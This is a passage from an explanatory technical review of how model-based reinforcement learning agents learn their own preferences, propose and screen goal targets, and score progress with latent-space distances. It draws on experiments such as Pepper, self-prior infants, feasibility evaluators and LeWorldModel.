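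The second stage lasts 50 episodes. The agent replans at every step, as PlaNet does. It simulates random action sequences for up to 15 steps and scores them by expected free energy, using the current preference. When the episode ends, the agent adds the states to the counts, dᵢⱼ ← dᵢⱼ + α·sᵢⱼ, and uses the new counts in the next episode.

The counts have two indices, one for the latent variable and one for its value. In FrozenLake, the latent state has 50 variables with 64 possible values each, so the agent keeps 3,200 counts. None of them has a label such as "near the goal", so to find out what the agent prefers, someone has to watch where it goes or work out which situations produce the favoured codes.

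When Pepper scores a plan, it draws a preference at random from the Dirichlet distribution instead of using the average shares. These draws vary a lot while the counts are low, so the agent's preference is partly random at first. They vary less as the counts grow.

Pepper updates its counts with the states its model predicts before the model receives the new image. The agent therefore comes to prefer what its model predicted would happen. This makes little difference as long as the model predicts well.

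Pepper can also learn a preference over reward readings, starting with no bias towards high ones. FrozenLake has only four categories of reading, compared with 64 values for each latent variable.

### Pepper on changing maps

The FrozenLake maps for Pepper were 16 by 16 tiles, with a goal, a sub-goal and holes. The researchers removed the reward signal, but the agents could still tell the kinds of tile apart. Each episode lasted 50 steps. The map either stayed constant or changed every 40, 20, 10 or 1 steps, which the researchers called 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% volatility. They ran ten random seeds at each level.

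To measure exploration, they compared the agent's routes in different episodes using the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest gap between any position on one route and the nearest position on the other. An agent that repeats its route scores low, and one that goes somewhere new each time scores high.

On a constant map, the agents that learned preferences over latent states stayed in a small patch of the lake, and their preferences grew more precise with each episode. When the map began to change, they encountered new states, their counts spread over more values, and they explored more. Exploration was highest at 50% volatility.

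At 100%, when the map changed at every step, the agents went back to fixed habits. They learned to prefer two locations and headed for whichever was nearer to their starting point, regardless of the map. Sajid and colleagues compare this to the "noisy TV" problem, in which a curious agent gets stuck watching random images because they are always new, but the Pepper agents ignored the noise. The latent states inferred from images varied much more than those the model predicted, and the researchers suggest that this caused the return to fixed preferences. Because Pepper counts predicted states, its counts may have stayed concentrated while the images kept changing.

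Some of the gap between 0% (the constant map) and the other rates may come from where the agent started. It always started in the same place on the constant map, but somewhere different in each episode on the changing maps. Different starting points make routes differ even if the agent's preference stays the same. The peak at 50% and the fall at 100% don't have this problem, because the starting point varied in both cases.

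The agents that learned preferences over reward readings showed no clear change in preferences as volatility rose. Neutral tiles covered most of the map, so they dominated the counts at every rate, though some agents preferred sub-goal tiles. The agents that learned over reward readings also explored more when the map changed, but at 100% volatility they did not clearly return to fixed habits. Sajid and colleagues conclude that Pepper needs many categories to learn distinct preferences. The way a builder's model divides up the world therefore partly determines which preferences the agent can form.

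### Grey walls

The researchers also tested Pepper in TileWorld, a small three-dimensional room with grey walls and red and green floor tiles. The agent saw the room as 32-by-32-pixel images. In the volatile version, the floor switched between its original layout and a random one every ten steps. Three agents learned for 50 episodes of 200 steps.

The agents came to prefer looking at the grey walls, whether they learned preferences over latent states or over reward readings. An agent that started next to a wall stayed there. The researchers say this happened because the agents quickly accumulated counts for grey walls, the room had few distinct states, and the model predicted the future well. The walls also stayed the same while the floor changed, which probably contributed.

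Three agents in one room are a small sample, but the result fits the way the method works. The agents had no task, and facing a wall gave them a predictable view. A designer who hoped they would learn to find the green tiles would have had no reason to expect it, because the counts contained no information about which tiles mattered to the designer.

### Forgetting old preferences

In another FrozenLake test with five agents, the researchers gave Pepper a sliding window of five episodes, so older counts dropped out as new ones came in. The agents then gained and lost preferences even when the map stayed constant. One agent gradually shifted its preference from latent value 24 to value 11.

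With forgetting, the agents explored at every rate of change, slightly more at the higher rates, and no longer returned to fixed habits at 100%. Forgetting therefore solves the problem of entrenched counts, but the agent no longer holds a preference for long. Adjusting the length of the window alone can't make the agent drop an outdated preference while keeping a valuable one, because the window treats all old counts alike.

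### What the frozen model leaves untested

Freezing the model was a good way to isolate the effect of preference learning, since any change in behaviour during the second stage had to come from the counts. But in most working agents the model would still be learning, and preferences would affect what data it learns from by affecting where the agent goes. The model would improve in the places the agent prefers and stay poor elsewhere.

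*Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) found this effect in simulated agents with several bodily needs. Giving more weight to one need changed what the agents learned about how their bodily states produce sensations, even though the learning rule did not include the preference. An agent that concentrated on one need passed through a narrower range of bodily states, and its estimates for states outside that range stayed close to their starting values. The average error over the whole model is therefore a poor measure of how well such an agent knows the states it visits.

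If Pepper's model kept learning, Pepper would probably reinforce its habits in a second way. The corridor robot would visit cells 2 and 3 because it prefers them, predict them better because it visits them, and rarely test its predictions for cells 4 and 5. If someone opened a shortcut to the charger, the robot might not find out. The reward for gaining information could counteract this, since the robot has more to learn in the cells it rarely visits. We can't tell from Pepper's experiments which effect would be stronger.

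The changes in the test maps were also less new to the model than the word "volatility" suggests, because the researchers had trained the FrozenLake model on maps that changed every five steps and the TileWorld model on a room that changed every ten. The agents' body and actions stayed the same. The results therefore show how a preference develops in an environment whose changes the model has already learned to represent. They do not cover an agent that meets a new kind of change, or one whose encoder is retrained so that the old codes stand for different situations and 3,200 counts are attached to the wrong ones.

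### The designer's loss of control

Pepper removes the reward function, which is the only clear way for a designer to tell the agent what to do. Sajid and colleagues say that Pepper would not be appropriate where someone has to control the agent's behaviour, such as in autonomous vehicles. Anyone who used it there would have to establish precise preferences under supervision. They also warn that an inadequate world model may lead to preferences that don't match the agent's observations.

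A builder can set a preference beforehand through the starting counts. If the charger's cell, cell 5, starts with a count of 101 and the others start at 1, cell 5 still has a preference of 0.88 after the robot's ten steps in cells 2 and 3. But every later visit to another cell lowers that preference. To keep it, the builder has to lower the learning rate or stop the counting, and the robot then learns little or nothing from experience about what to prefer.

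### When familiarity is useful

Some environments make familiar states hard to maintain, and there a preference for them can produce useful skills. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, tested this with reinforcement learning. Their method, surprise minimizing reinforcement learning, fits a probability distribution to the states an agent has visited in the current episode and rewards it by

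r(sₜ) = ln p(sₜ)

where p comes from the states before sₜ. The reward is higher when the new state resembles earlier ones. In the corridor, this would be Pepper's preference for cells with the counts cleared at the start of every episode.

Agents given no reward for the task itself learned to clear rows in the video game Tetris, avoid fireballs in the shooter Doom, and keep a simulated humanoid from falling off a cliff. In Tetris, bad play fills the board with new arrangements of blocks, while clearing rows keeps returning it to a nearly empty state, so the familiar state is also the one a good player wants.

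Berseth and colleagues chose environments that become disordered unless the agent acts. They note that in a static environment the agent may satisfy the same objective trivially. The empty corridor is static, and so is FrozenLake with a constant map, where Pepper's agents settled into a small patch. Whether familiarity leads to useful behaviour therefore depends on whether the environment's disturbances threaten something the builder also wants to protect.

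Unlike Pepper, SMiRL also plans for changes in its own preference. Its policy takes the current distribution and the number of steps so far as inputs, so it can learn to enter unfamiliar states that lead to familiar ones later. In one test, an agent had to escape enemies through doors that moved between episodes before it reached a safe, predictable room. Pepper's planner uses the preference from past episodes and ignores how future visits will change it.

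*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes an agent that chooses between seeking familiar states and surprising ones. It chooses based on how much its behaviour changes the entropy of the states it visits, compared with acting at random. The agent can make the most difference by looking for surprises when everything is already predictable, and by creating order when everything is changing. Nobody therefore needs to know in advance which kind of environment the agent will face. However, the method measures only how much influence the agent has, and an agent can have a lot of influence without doing anything useful.

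### A simulated infant and a sticker

In *Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors via Active Inference with Self-Prior*, Kim, Kanazawa and colleagues (2025) used familiarity to explain why infants reach for things that touch their bodies. Their agent learns a probability distribution over its bodily sensations, called a self-prior, and then uses it as its preference. The setting resembles an earlier study in which a researcher placed a silent toy on a blind infant's body.

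In the simpler of their two experiments, the agent's right hand could be in one of five positions, numbered 0 to 4, along or just beyond its left arm. The arm had touch sensors at positions 1, 2 and 3. Each sensor could be on or off, giving eight touch patterns and, combined with the five hand positions, 40 possible observations. At each step the hand moved left, moved right or stayed put, and the agent considered all 81 four-step plans. The researchers gave it a perfect model of its body so that it had nothing to gain from exploring.

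The self-prior started with equal probabilities for all 40 observations, and a sticker on the arm produced no particular reaction. The agent then moved at random for 10,000 steps without a sticker and recorded how often each observation occurred. Without a sticker, each hand position has exactly one touch pattern, with a single touch under the hand when it is over the arm and no touch otherwise. If the hand spent equal time in each position, five observations would each have a probability of about 0.2, and the other 35 would have probabilities close to zero.

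When the researchers put a sticker on position 1 while the hand was at position 4, the agent felt a touch where its hand was not. This observation had a very low probability under the self-prior. Plans that brought the hand to the sticker scored better because the agent would then feel the touch where its hand was, as usual. The agent moved its hand to position 1, and then to position 3 when the researchers moved the sticker there.

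The agent then moved at random for another 20,000 steps with the sticker on position 3. Afterwards it no longer reached consistently for a sticker there, but it still reached for one on position 1. With the same body and stimulus, the agent behaved differently after different experience, as one would expect of a preference made from counts.

In this experiment, the agent satisfies its preference by covering the sticker with its hand, and the sticker stays on the arm. This works because the self-prior ranks observations, and a hand on a sticker feels the same as a hand on a bare arm. This is a harmless version of the weakness that Ring and Orseau's delusion box exposes.

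### The continuous version

The second experiment used a simulated body with continuous movement. Its right arm could bend at the shoulder and elbow, and the hand could move up and down. The agent received these three values and an 80-by-30 grid of touch readings from its left forearm. It learned a world model of the type used in PlaNet, along with a policy and an estimate of future expected free energy. A neural network that learns probability densities replaced the table of frequencies.

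Training ran for 2,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. Half the episodes had a sticker on the arm, so that the world model and the policy would learn how stickers behave. But the researchers selected the self-prior's training data so that only about 5% of the episodes included a sticker. The agent could therefore predict what a sticker would do, even though a sticker was unusual under its learned preference.

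After training, the agent reached for a sticker, kept touching it and eventually removed it. The simulation removes a sticker once the centre of the hand has stayed within 10 mm of the sticker's centre for ten consecutive steps. The researchers tested eight trained agents on eight environment seeds each, for a total of 64 runs. Expected free energy fell when the hand reached the sticker and was lowest after the sticker came off.

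The hand also reached for the sticker from a starting point off the arm. Touch alone could not explain this, because a sticker and a fingertip each produce a single point of contact. The self-prior had to combine touch with the hand's position to distinguish them. The hand sometimes brushed the arm on the way, and the second point of contact briefly made the observations less familiar, but the agent kept reaching.

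Kim and colleagues say they fixed the share of sticker episodes because their network learned from stored data without regard to order, which made gradual change hard to study. Fixing the share also gave them a great deal of influence over the goal. If most of the self-prior's data had included stickers, the agent would presumably have treated them as a normal part of its body. The researchers decided which experiences would count as normal, even though they didn't write "remove the sticker" into the agent. A builder can therefore steer a learned preference by selecting the data, without writing a reward function, if the builder can foresee what the agent will infer from the selection.

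### How the self-prior differs from Pepper

The self-prior is a preference over observations, whereas Pepper's best-known results come from preferences over latent states. Kim and colleagues chose observations so that they could combine a learned preference with one that a designer has fixed. They divide the observations into a part oᴱ that the agent needs to keep within set limits, such as its battery level, and a part oᴵ that may vary freely, such as touch on the arm. They assume that the two parts are independent:

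P*(o) = P*(oᴱ) · P*(oᴵ)

The designer sets the first factor, and the agent learns the second. In their view, Pepper could not explicitly integrate the two kinds of motivation. Their experiments used only the learned factor, so it is still unclear how the two would work together.

Pepper's world model is complete before preference learning begins, whereas in the continuous sticker experiment the model, the policy and the self-prior all trained over the same 2,000 episodes. This is closer to an agent that learns throughout its life, although the self-prior still had its own training objective and data selection. Kim and colleagues regard this separation as a limitation, and suggest that a higher level of the model might eventually learn the self-prior from long-term experience. They also expect the learning rate to matter, since the agent may react compulsively to small changes if it is too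 high and ignore new stimuli if it is too low.

Before relying on a combined preference, a builder would have to check whether it outweighs the robot's habit, which in the corridor depends on when the fixed preference is added. Suppose the designer gives the reading "charging" a probability of 0.9 and "not charging" 0.1, and multiplies this fixed preference by the one the robot learned from its ten steps. Each step on the charger then has a risk of 2.8, and each step spent moving between cells 2 and 3 has an average risk of 3.2, so the robot is better off on the charger once it gets there. If the designer adds the fixed preference only after 20 such steps, the risks are 3.3 and 3.1, and the robot is better off moving between the two cells out of habit.

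A stronger fixed preference only delays this. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the habit catches up after about 200 steps, because the fixed preference always contributes the same amount while the learned share of a cell the robot never visits keeps shrinking and the cell's risk keeps growing. A builder who combines the two has to either limit the learned part, for example by capping the counts or letting them decay, or make sure the robot visits the charger often enough for it to become familiar.

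## Proposing goals and rejecting unreachable ones

An agent that forms its preference by counting visits can only prefer states it has already been in. Other agents use a learned model to propose goal states, including some they have never visited, and then practise reaching them. They can learn many skills this way without a designer's reward. However, a proposed state may not exist, or the agent may be unable to reach it from its current state.

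### Practising self-chosen targets

Suppose the corridor robot has no reward and has to find its own goals. At the start of an episode, its generator, the component that proposes target states, outputs cell 5. The robot starts in cell 3 and plans or acts towards the target for a few steps, but it does not yet move reliably and ends up in cell 2. This attempt teaches it little about reaching cell 5 but shows one way to get from cell 3 to cell 2, so the robot stores a second copy of the episode with cell 2 as the target. This technique is called hindsight relabelling. The robot then updates its policy and its models on the stored episodes and proposes another target.

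An early system of this kind was RIG (reinforcement learning with imagined goals). According to *Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals* (2020), the agent first collects images and trains a model that compresses them into latent codes. It then samples codes from the model as targets and trains a policy to reach them from the current code. In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018), half of the relabelled targets were states the agent reached later in the same episode, and half were new samples from the image model.

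LEXA, from *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (2021), trained two policies inside a world model. The explorer looked for states where an ensemble of predictors disagreed, and the achiever practised reaching images drawn at random from past experience. *Planning Goals for Exploration* (2023) replaced the random draw with a search for goals that would help the agent explore.

A recent successor, *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026), also trains its goal-reaching policy on trajectories generated by a Dreamer-type world model. It chooses targets from demonstrations to match what the agent can currently do. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent for three-dimensional virtual worlds that trains on its own scored attempts at tasks. Google's Gemini model proposes the tasks, and a second Gemini-based model scores the attempts. Both systems get their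 targets partly from outside the agent, which makes absurd targets less likely but gives the agent less control over what it practises.

### Why a generator proposes impossible states

Suppose a wall now separates cells 3 and 4, and the robot is to the left of it. The robot has images of the charger in cell 5 from earlier episodes that started on the other side, so its generator can produce an accurate image of that cell. But no sequence of moves leads there from cells 1 to 3, and the image contains no information about whether a route exists.

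A generator can also produce states that don't exist. It is usually a neural network that learns to produce states resembling its examples, so it can combine features that never occur together, such as a view from the left end with the charger in it. Averaging causes similar errors. *FF-JEPA* (2026) describes a predictor that outputs the mean of the possible next subgoals, which are intermediate targets on the way to a goal. Although its training examples are all reachable, their mean may not be. If half the demonstrations go left from a junction and half go right, the mean may lie inside the wall between the two passages. The paper instead proposes sampling several possible paths and using the world model to select the most feasible one.

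Searching for a good target can make matters worse, because the search may choose targets that score well only through errors in the model. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found this with LeWorldModel, a latent world model, in a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block. The subgoals the agent generated were diffuse and did not match configurations it could reach. The search had found actions that looked good at the final step but gave the controller no useful intermediate states to aim for. When the researchers replaced the generated subgoals with true future states from recorded data, the agent succeeded in 73.3% of trials.

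Generated subgoals can still be very useful. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner without subgoals failed every time it tried to pick up and place a cup or a box with a real robot arm. With subgoals people chose, it succeeded in 80% of trials with each object. A hierarchical planner that produced its own subgoals from a single goal image succeeded in 70% of trials with the cup and 60% with the box.

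### What makes a target infeasible

Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, accept that generators will make such errors and add a component that rejects bad targets afterwards. They define a target g as a set of states, which may contain only one. D(s, g) is the number of steps an agent takes to reach the target for the first time, starting from state s and following its policy. If it never gets there, D is infinite. The feasibility of the target within τ steps is

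P(D ≤ τ) = P(D = 1) + P(D = 2) + … + P(D = τ)

and the target is infeasible within τ steps if this probability is 0. For example, suppose there is no wall, the robot always tries to move right, and its wheels slip on half its moves at random. From cell 3, it reaches cell 5 within two steps with a probability of 0.25 and within three steps with a probability of 0.5.

A permanently infeasible target, such as a sixth cell in the five-cell corridor, matches no state the agent could ever reach. A temporarily infeasible target is a real state that the agent can't reach from where it is now. If there is a wall between cells 3 and 4, cell 5 is temporarily infeasible for a robot in cell 3 but not for one in cell 4. In some environments the agent can get from any state to any other, so no state is temporarily infeasible.

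A target made up of several states is feasible if the agent can reach at least one of them. So the target "next to a charger" remains feasible behind the wall if there is a second charger in cell 1.

Infeasible targets can distort planning because a planner values a target as the sum of the reward collected on the way and the discounted value of the state where the attempt ends. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 per step on the charger, staying in cell 5 forever is worth 10. Aiming for it from cell 3 is worth 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 9 if there is no wall. If there is a wall, the robot never arrives and earns 0, but a planner that assumes every imagined target is reachable still calculates 9. It will then choose the charger over any reachable target worth less than 9.

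### The feasibility evaluator

The added component, called a feasibility evaluator, takes a state and a target and estimates the distribution of D. For each recorded move from s to the next state s′, it applies the rule

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

If s′ belongs to the target, D(s′, g) is 0. If the episode ends in s′ without the agent reaching the target, D(s′, g) is infinite.

Without the wall, a move right from cell 4 reaches cell 5, so the estimate for cell 4 becomes 1. A move right from cell 3 leads to cell 4, so the estimate for cell 3 becomes 2. With the wall, a move right from cell 3 leaves the robot in place, and the rule sets the estimate for cell 3 to one more than its current value. A move left leads to cell 2, which also has no route to the target. None of the three cells on the left ever gets a small value from a neighbour, so their estimates keep rising.

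The evaluator outputs a histogram, with 16 bins in the experiments. The first bin gives the probability of arriving in one step, the second in two, and so on. Adding up the first τ bins gives the feasibility within τ steps, so a planner can use the same evaluator for short and long horizons. Some planners need discounts, which they can get from the histogram by replacing each number of steps t with γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor. Because the estimates stop at 16 steps, the evaluator can't distinguish a target that is much further away from one that is unreachable.

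The evaluator needs only a test of whether a state belongs to the target, not labels from people. It learns from the agent's recorded moves, so a builder can add it without changing the agent much. Its estimates depend on the agent's policy as well as the environment. If the robot hasn't learned to open a door, reaching the room behind it counts as infeasible, and the estimate has to change once the robot learns.

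### Why the evaluator needs examples of failure

This rule alone doesn't make the evaluator reliable, because its estimates also depend on its training targets. The usual way to relabel an episode is to choose a state that the agent reached later in it, so every target is reachable. In the corridor with the wall, a robot that starts on the left would train its evaluator only on targets in cells 1 to 3. When the planner queries the evaluator about cell 5, the evaluator has to extrapolate and may estimate that the charger is two steps away.

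More episodes of the same kind won't correct this error, because none of them pairs a state on the left with a target on the right. Zhao and colleagues call such a false belief a delusion, a term borrowed from psychiatry. An agent whose evaluator has this error still pursues impossible targets, even though it appears to check them.

They therefore add two sources of training targets, which they call "generate" and "pertask", to the two in common use:

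| Source | Where the target comes from | What the evaluator learns | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future | A later state in the same episode | Distances to states the agent went on to reach | Contains no unreachable targets |
| Episode | Any state in the same episode | Accurate short distances | Covers little of the environment if episodes are short |
| Generate | The generator's own proposals | To reject states that don't exist | Requires running the generator during training |
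| Pertask | States from any episode of the same task | Long distances, and which real states are out of reach | Spends little training on short distances |

In the corridor, "pertask" can take an image of cell 5 from an episode that started on the right and pair it with a move in cell 2. Training then correctly raises the estimate for that pair. "Generate" does the same for an image of a sixth cell, which no episode could contain. Zhao and colleagues mainly used a mixture of 50% "episode", 25% "pertask" and 25% "generate".

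The generator needs different training data from the evaluator. It should learn to propose useful targets, so training it on unreachable ones makes it worse. A generator trained on "future" targets produced fewer temporarily infeasible states than one trained on "episode" or "pertask" targets. Builders should therefore relabel the stored experience separately for each component.

### Tests on different planners

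Zhao and colleagues tested the evaluator in two grid worlds. In SwordShieldMonster, an agent has to cross a lava field, collect a sword and a shield, and then reach a monster. Touching the lava, or the monster without both items, ends the episode. The agent can't put an item down, so once it picks up the sword, it can never return to a state without it, and such states become temporarily infeasible. RandDistShift is a simpler version in which the agent starts with both items, so the only infeasible targets are permanent ones.

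The agents trained on 50 layouts, mostly of 12 by 12 cells. Training took 1.5 million steps in SwordShieldMonster. The researchers used 80 new layouts, 20 at each of four lava densities, to test the agents that choose targets while acting. They repeated every experiment with 20 random seeds. They plot the improvements over training and don't give a single figure for them.

The first agent, Skipper, proposes a set of states, links them in a graph by estimated rewards and distances, and heads for the next state on the best route. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, reports that about 3% of Skipper's proposals in SwordShieldMonster were permanently infeasible and about 5% were temporarily infeasible. Even a few such states can mislead the planner, because it picks the best route and an infeasible state can look like a shortcut between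 distant parts of the grid. With the evaluator, Skipper estimated distances to both kinds of infeasible target more accurately, chose them less often and succeeded more often on new layouts.

Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) also trained Skipper's estimator on one source at a time in an earlier version of the work, *Identifying and Addressing Delusions for Target-Directed Decision Making*. With "pertask" alone, Skipper had the lowest success rate of all the versions, because it misjudged short distances. With "generate" alone, it learned to reject nonexistent states but judged ordinary ones badly. With "episode" alone, it estimated ordinary targets accurately but still pursued infeasible ones. Mixtures did better than any single source, and the best mixture depended on the environment, with "pertask" helping most in SwordShieldMonster and "generate" in RandDistShift.

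LEAP, the second agent, searches for a whole sequence of subgoals using the cross-entropy method, as PlaNet does for actions. One infeasible subgoal makes the sequence infeasible. If 8% of proposals are infeasible, as with Skipper, a random sequence of three has at least one about 22% of the time. The search can raise this percentage by favouring sequences that look short. LEAP failed so often on the 12-by-12 SwordShieldMonster grid that the researchers switched to an 8-by-8 one. The evaluator reduced the number of infeasible subgoals and improved success in both environments, with a larger gain in RandDistShift.

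Dyna, the third agent, uses a one-step model to imagine extra moves between real steps and learns from them as if they had happened. It doesn't choose targets while acting. If the model imagines the corridor robot going through the wall, the charger's value spreads to the wrong side of the wall. The modified Dyna ignored an imagined move if the evaluator gave it less than a 5% chance of happening in one step. Its value estimates became more accurate, and it performed significantly better on the training layouts in both environments. Here the evaluator checked the world model itself, which a planner can't do by rerunning the same model.

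The researchers also tested targets that included the cells next to the intended one, up to five states in all. The evaluator's errors fell for every kind of target, but the agents only moved at random, so the test did not measure success at a task.

The result for DreamerV2 was much weaker, with a negligible gain on a set of Atari games with 100,000 steps of experience. DreamerV2's latent states rarely repeat exactly, so Zhao and colleagues counted two states as the same if their deterministic parts and their predicted values, rewards and discounts were similar enough. They excluded suspicious imagined states from the calculation of future reward. They suggest that Dreamer's latent states took too long to stabilise, but they lacked the computing power for longer runs. The evidence for the evaluator is therefore good in small grids, but not yet in agents that learn a latent state from images.

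### Other ways to keep targets within reach

Other planners use different safeguards. *GEMS* (2026) sometimes replaces a generated subgoal with a similar state that the agent has experienced. This avoids nonexistent states, but a remembered state may still be unreachable, like cell 5 behind the wall. *Dream What I Can* (2026) uses a learned estimate of reachability to choose subgoals for a robot arm. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026) restricts the search to keep subgoals reliable.

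*SAGE* (2026) addresses the related problem that a subgoal doesn't specify the actions that lead to it. A component trained on recorded movements proposes plausible actions, and a frozen world model predicts which of them will get closest to the subgoal. This check is only as reliable as the model's predictions. In the corridor, an accurate model would predict that no moves from cell 3 lead to the charger, but a model trained before the wall existed would predict that the plan works.

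### What a feasibility check leaves open

A feasible target may still be a bad one. The hole that attracted some of Sajid and colleagues' agents was easy to reach, and an evaluator would have approved it. If there were a staircase at the left end of the corridor, "at the bottom of the stairs" would be a feasible target for a robot on wheels. To avoid such targets, an agent also needs a preference that ranks them low. Skipper gets this preference from the task's reward, but an agent that picks its own targets for their novelty may have no such preference.

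The evaluator may also be wrong in a new environment. The test layouts were new to the agents, but the rules of movement were the same as in training. Zhao states that the method doesn't apply when the local dynamics are inconsistent or unknown, and would like to test it in environments with more complex features than grids. Zhao also connects the evaluator to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. The connection is that the evaluator lets the agent reject some wrong targets. But the agent rejects them only if they are infeasible.

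If somebody builds a wall in the corridor after training, the evaluator still approves the charger, and the robot's failed attempts to reach it provide data to correct the estimate. If somebody removes the wall, the evaluator keeps rejecting the charger, so the robot doesn't try to reach it and may never find out that the way is open. A designer who expects such changes could let the agent occasionally attempt rejected targets where failure would do no harm.

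## Measuring progress towards a goal in the model

A planner with a reachable target still needs a score that improves as the agent gets closer to it. Many planners built in 2026 take this score from the world model. The builder supplies an image of the goal, and the planner favours action sequences whose predicted outcome lies close to that image in latent space. Nobody has to write a reward function or train a reward model, but the method assumes that a state close to the goal in latent space is also only a few steps from it in the environment.

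### Distance as a preference

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a small model of this kind. Its encoder produces latent states of 192 numbers, and its predictor does the job of PlaNet's transition model. To plan, the encoder also turns the goal image into a latent state z*, and the planner minimises

cost = ‖ẑ − z*‖²

where ẑ is the latent state that the model predicts for the end of the plan. In words, the planner subtracts the two lists number by number, squares the differences and adds them up. Like PlaNet, it searches with the cross-entropy method and replans as it goes.

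LeWorldModel is trained to predict the next latent state accurately and to keep the latent states spread out, so that the encoder doesn't give every image the same code. Yu and Ye (2026) point out in *Time-to-Goal* that neither objective explicitly requires a state five steps from the goal to lie closer to it in latent space than a state 50 steps away.

Suppose the corridor bends into a hairpin, so that cells 1 and 5 lie side by side with a wall between them. If latent distance tracks straight-line distance, cell 1 is nearer than cell 2 to the charger in cell 5, although the robot needs four steps from cell 1 and only three from cell 2. A planner that looks only one step ahead would move the robot from cell 2 into cell 1 and keep it there.

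### Latent distance in two rooms

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, tested the assumption with a reproduction of LeWorldModel in TwoRoom, a simulated arena divided by a wall with a door in it. The planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. Poor prediction did not explain the drop. Even 75 steps ahead, the predictor's error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves, and the planner never planned more than 25 steps ahead.

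The cost was a better suspect. Singh encoded images of recorded positions and compared latent distance with straight-line distance for 7,140 pairs:

| True distance (arena units) | Mean latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

The correlation between the two distances was only 0.43. Latent distance flattens at about 80 units and falls beyond about 120, so an agent far from its goal can lower its cost by moving away. In 26 of the 37 failed episodes, the agent finished farther from the goal than it had started.

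The latent state did contain the agent's position, which a linear formula could recover almost perfectly. In their TwoRoom tests, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026, *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models*) found that this information had little influence because the part of the latent state that encodes it contributed only 0.5–0.7% of the squared distance. When they scored plans on that part alone, success rose from 1.7% to 90.8%. A much larger search with the original scoring method reached only 2.5%.

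### Replacing only the cost

Singh left the encoder and predictor unchanged and tried two other cost functions. One recovers positions from the latent states and measures the straight-line distance between them. The other is a small neural network that estimates how many steps apart two states are, and was trained on pairs of frames from the same recorded episode without position information. The table gives success on goals 100 steps away for Singh's model and the weights the original authors released.

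| Cost | Cost across the wall, compared with the same distance within a room | Success, Singh's model | Success, weights from Maes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent distance | 4% lower | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between recovered positions | Equal | 88% | 70% |
| Learned number of steps | 24% higher | 98% | 34% |

On Singh's model, the learned cost predicted straight-line distance less accurately than the recovered positions did, but it produced better plans. Singh suggests this is because the learned cost measures reachability, since an agent has to go through the door to get past the wall. That is plausible, but the difference between 88% and 98% is only five episodes out of 50. The evidence that both costs improve on latent distance is much stronger.

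With the original authors' weights, the simpler cost performed better. The learned cost was trained on encoded camera frames, but the planner applies it to states generated by the predictor. This difference hardly mattered with Singh's predictor, where the average error rose from 12.5 frames to 12.9. The original authors' predictor drifts further from the encoder's states, and the error rose from 10.4 frames to 18.0. A neural network can be very inaccurate on inputs unlike its training data, while a linear formula tends to degrade gradually.

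This can't be the whole explanation, because the 34% comes from a version of the network that Singh had already retrained on imagined states as well, cutting its error on them to 8.2 frames. However, those imagined states came from recorded actions, while the planner tries thousands of other action sequences and keeps the ones with the lowest cost. It probably still found states that the network scored too favourably.

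Singh tested four trained models in one environment, with one random seed for each. Among these four, the better a model's latent distance ranked true distance, the higher its success rate on distant goals. Prediction accuracy didn't indicate which models would succeed. The model with the largest one-step prediction error reached 80% of distant goals, and the one with the smallest reached 26%. The models also differed in how much history they used and how they represented actions, so the comparison doesn't show what makes latent distance usable.

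### Other environments and other repairs

Later work found the same weakness outside TwoRoom. In *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) measured how often latent distance correctly identified which of two neighbouring recorded states was closer to the goal. In navigation tasks, it was almost always correct for states next to the goal, but only 50–59% of the time for states six moves away, where guessing would give 50%. They also compared six ways of representing images on one maze, and accuracy fell as quickly with raw pixels as with a large encoder trained on video. A better encoder alone is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

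With robot arms, the cost overweighted the arm. Moving only the hand by 5 cm raised the cost 2.6 to 14 times as much as leaving the object in the wrong place. Even with perfect predictions from the simulator, the planner solved none of 72 object tasks. It solved 65 of them when the researchers replaced the final goal image with a frame 20 steps ahead in a recorded demonstration. Sakib and colleagues automate this by linking recorded frames into a graph and giving the planner a nearby frame on the shortest route to the goal. Success at pushing a T-shaped block to a goal 150 steps away rose from 5% to 71%. The method needs recordings that cover a route to the goal.

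Yu and Ye also used a cost learned from time, and raised average success on four tasks from 32.7% to 63.0%. When they scored every predicted state instead of only the last one or two, success at moving a cube fell to 4%, compared with 32% for plain latent distance. An arm that is still reaching for the cube can look far from the goal, so the cost penalised a necessary step. The training pairs also have to include states many steps apart. In one test by Li and colleagues, a cost trained on pairs at most 50 steps apart gave 35% success, compared with 97.5% for pairs from whole episodes.

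These costs measure how long the recorded agent took, which may be much longer than necessary. Many of them also assign the same cost in both directions, although a wheeled robot can roll down a step that it can't climb. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) proposes a cost that can differ by direction. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) adds the number of steps available as an input, so that the model learns whether the agent can arrive in time.

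### Comparing the planner's ranking with real outcomes

A planner's cost has to put plans in the right order, but it doesn't have to equal the real distance. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calls this correct ordering decision-metric alignment and offers two ways to measure it.

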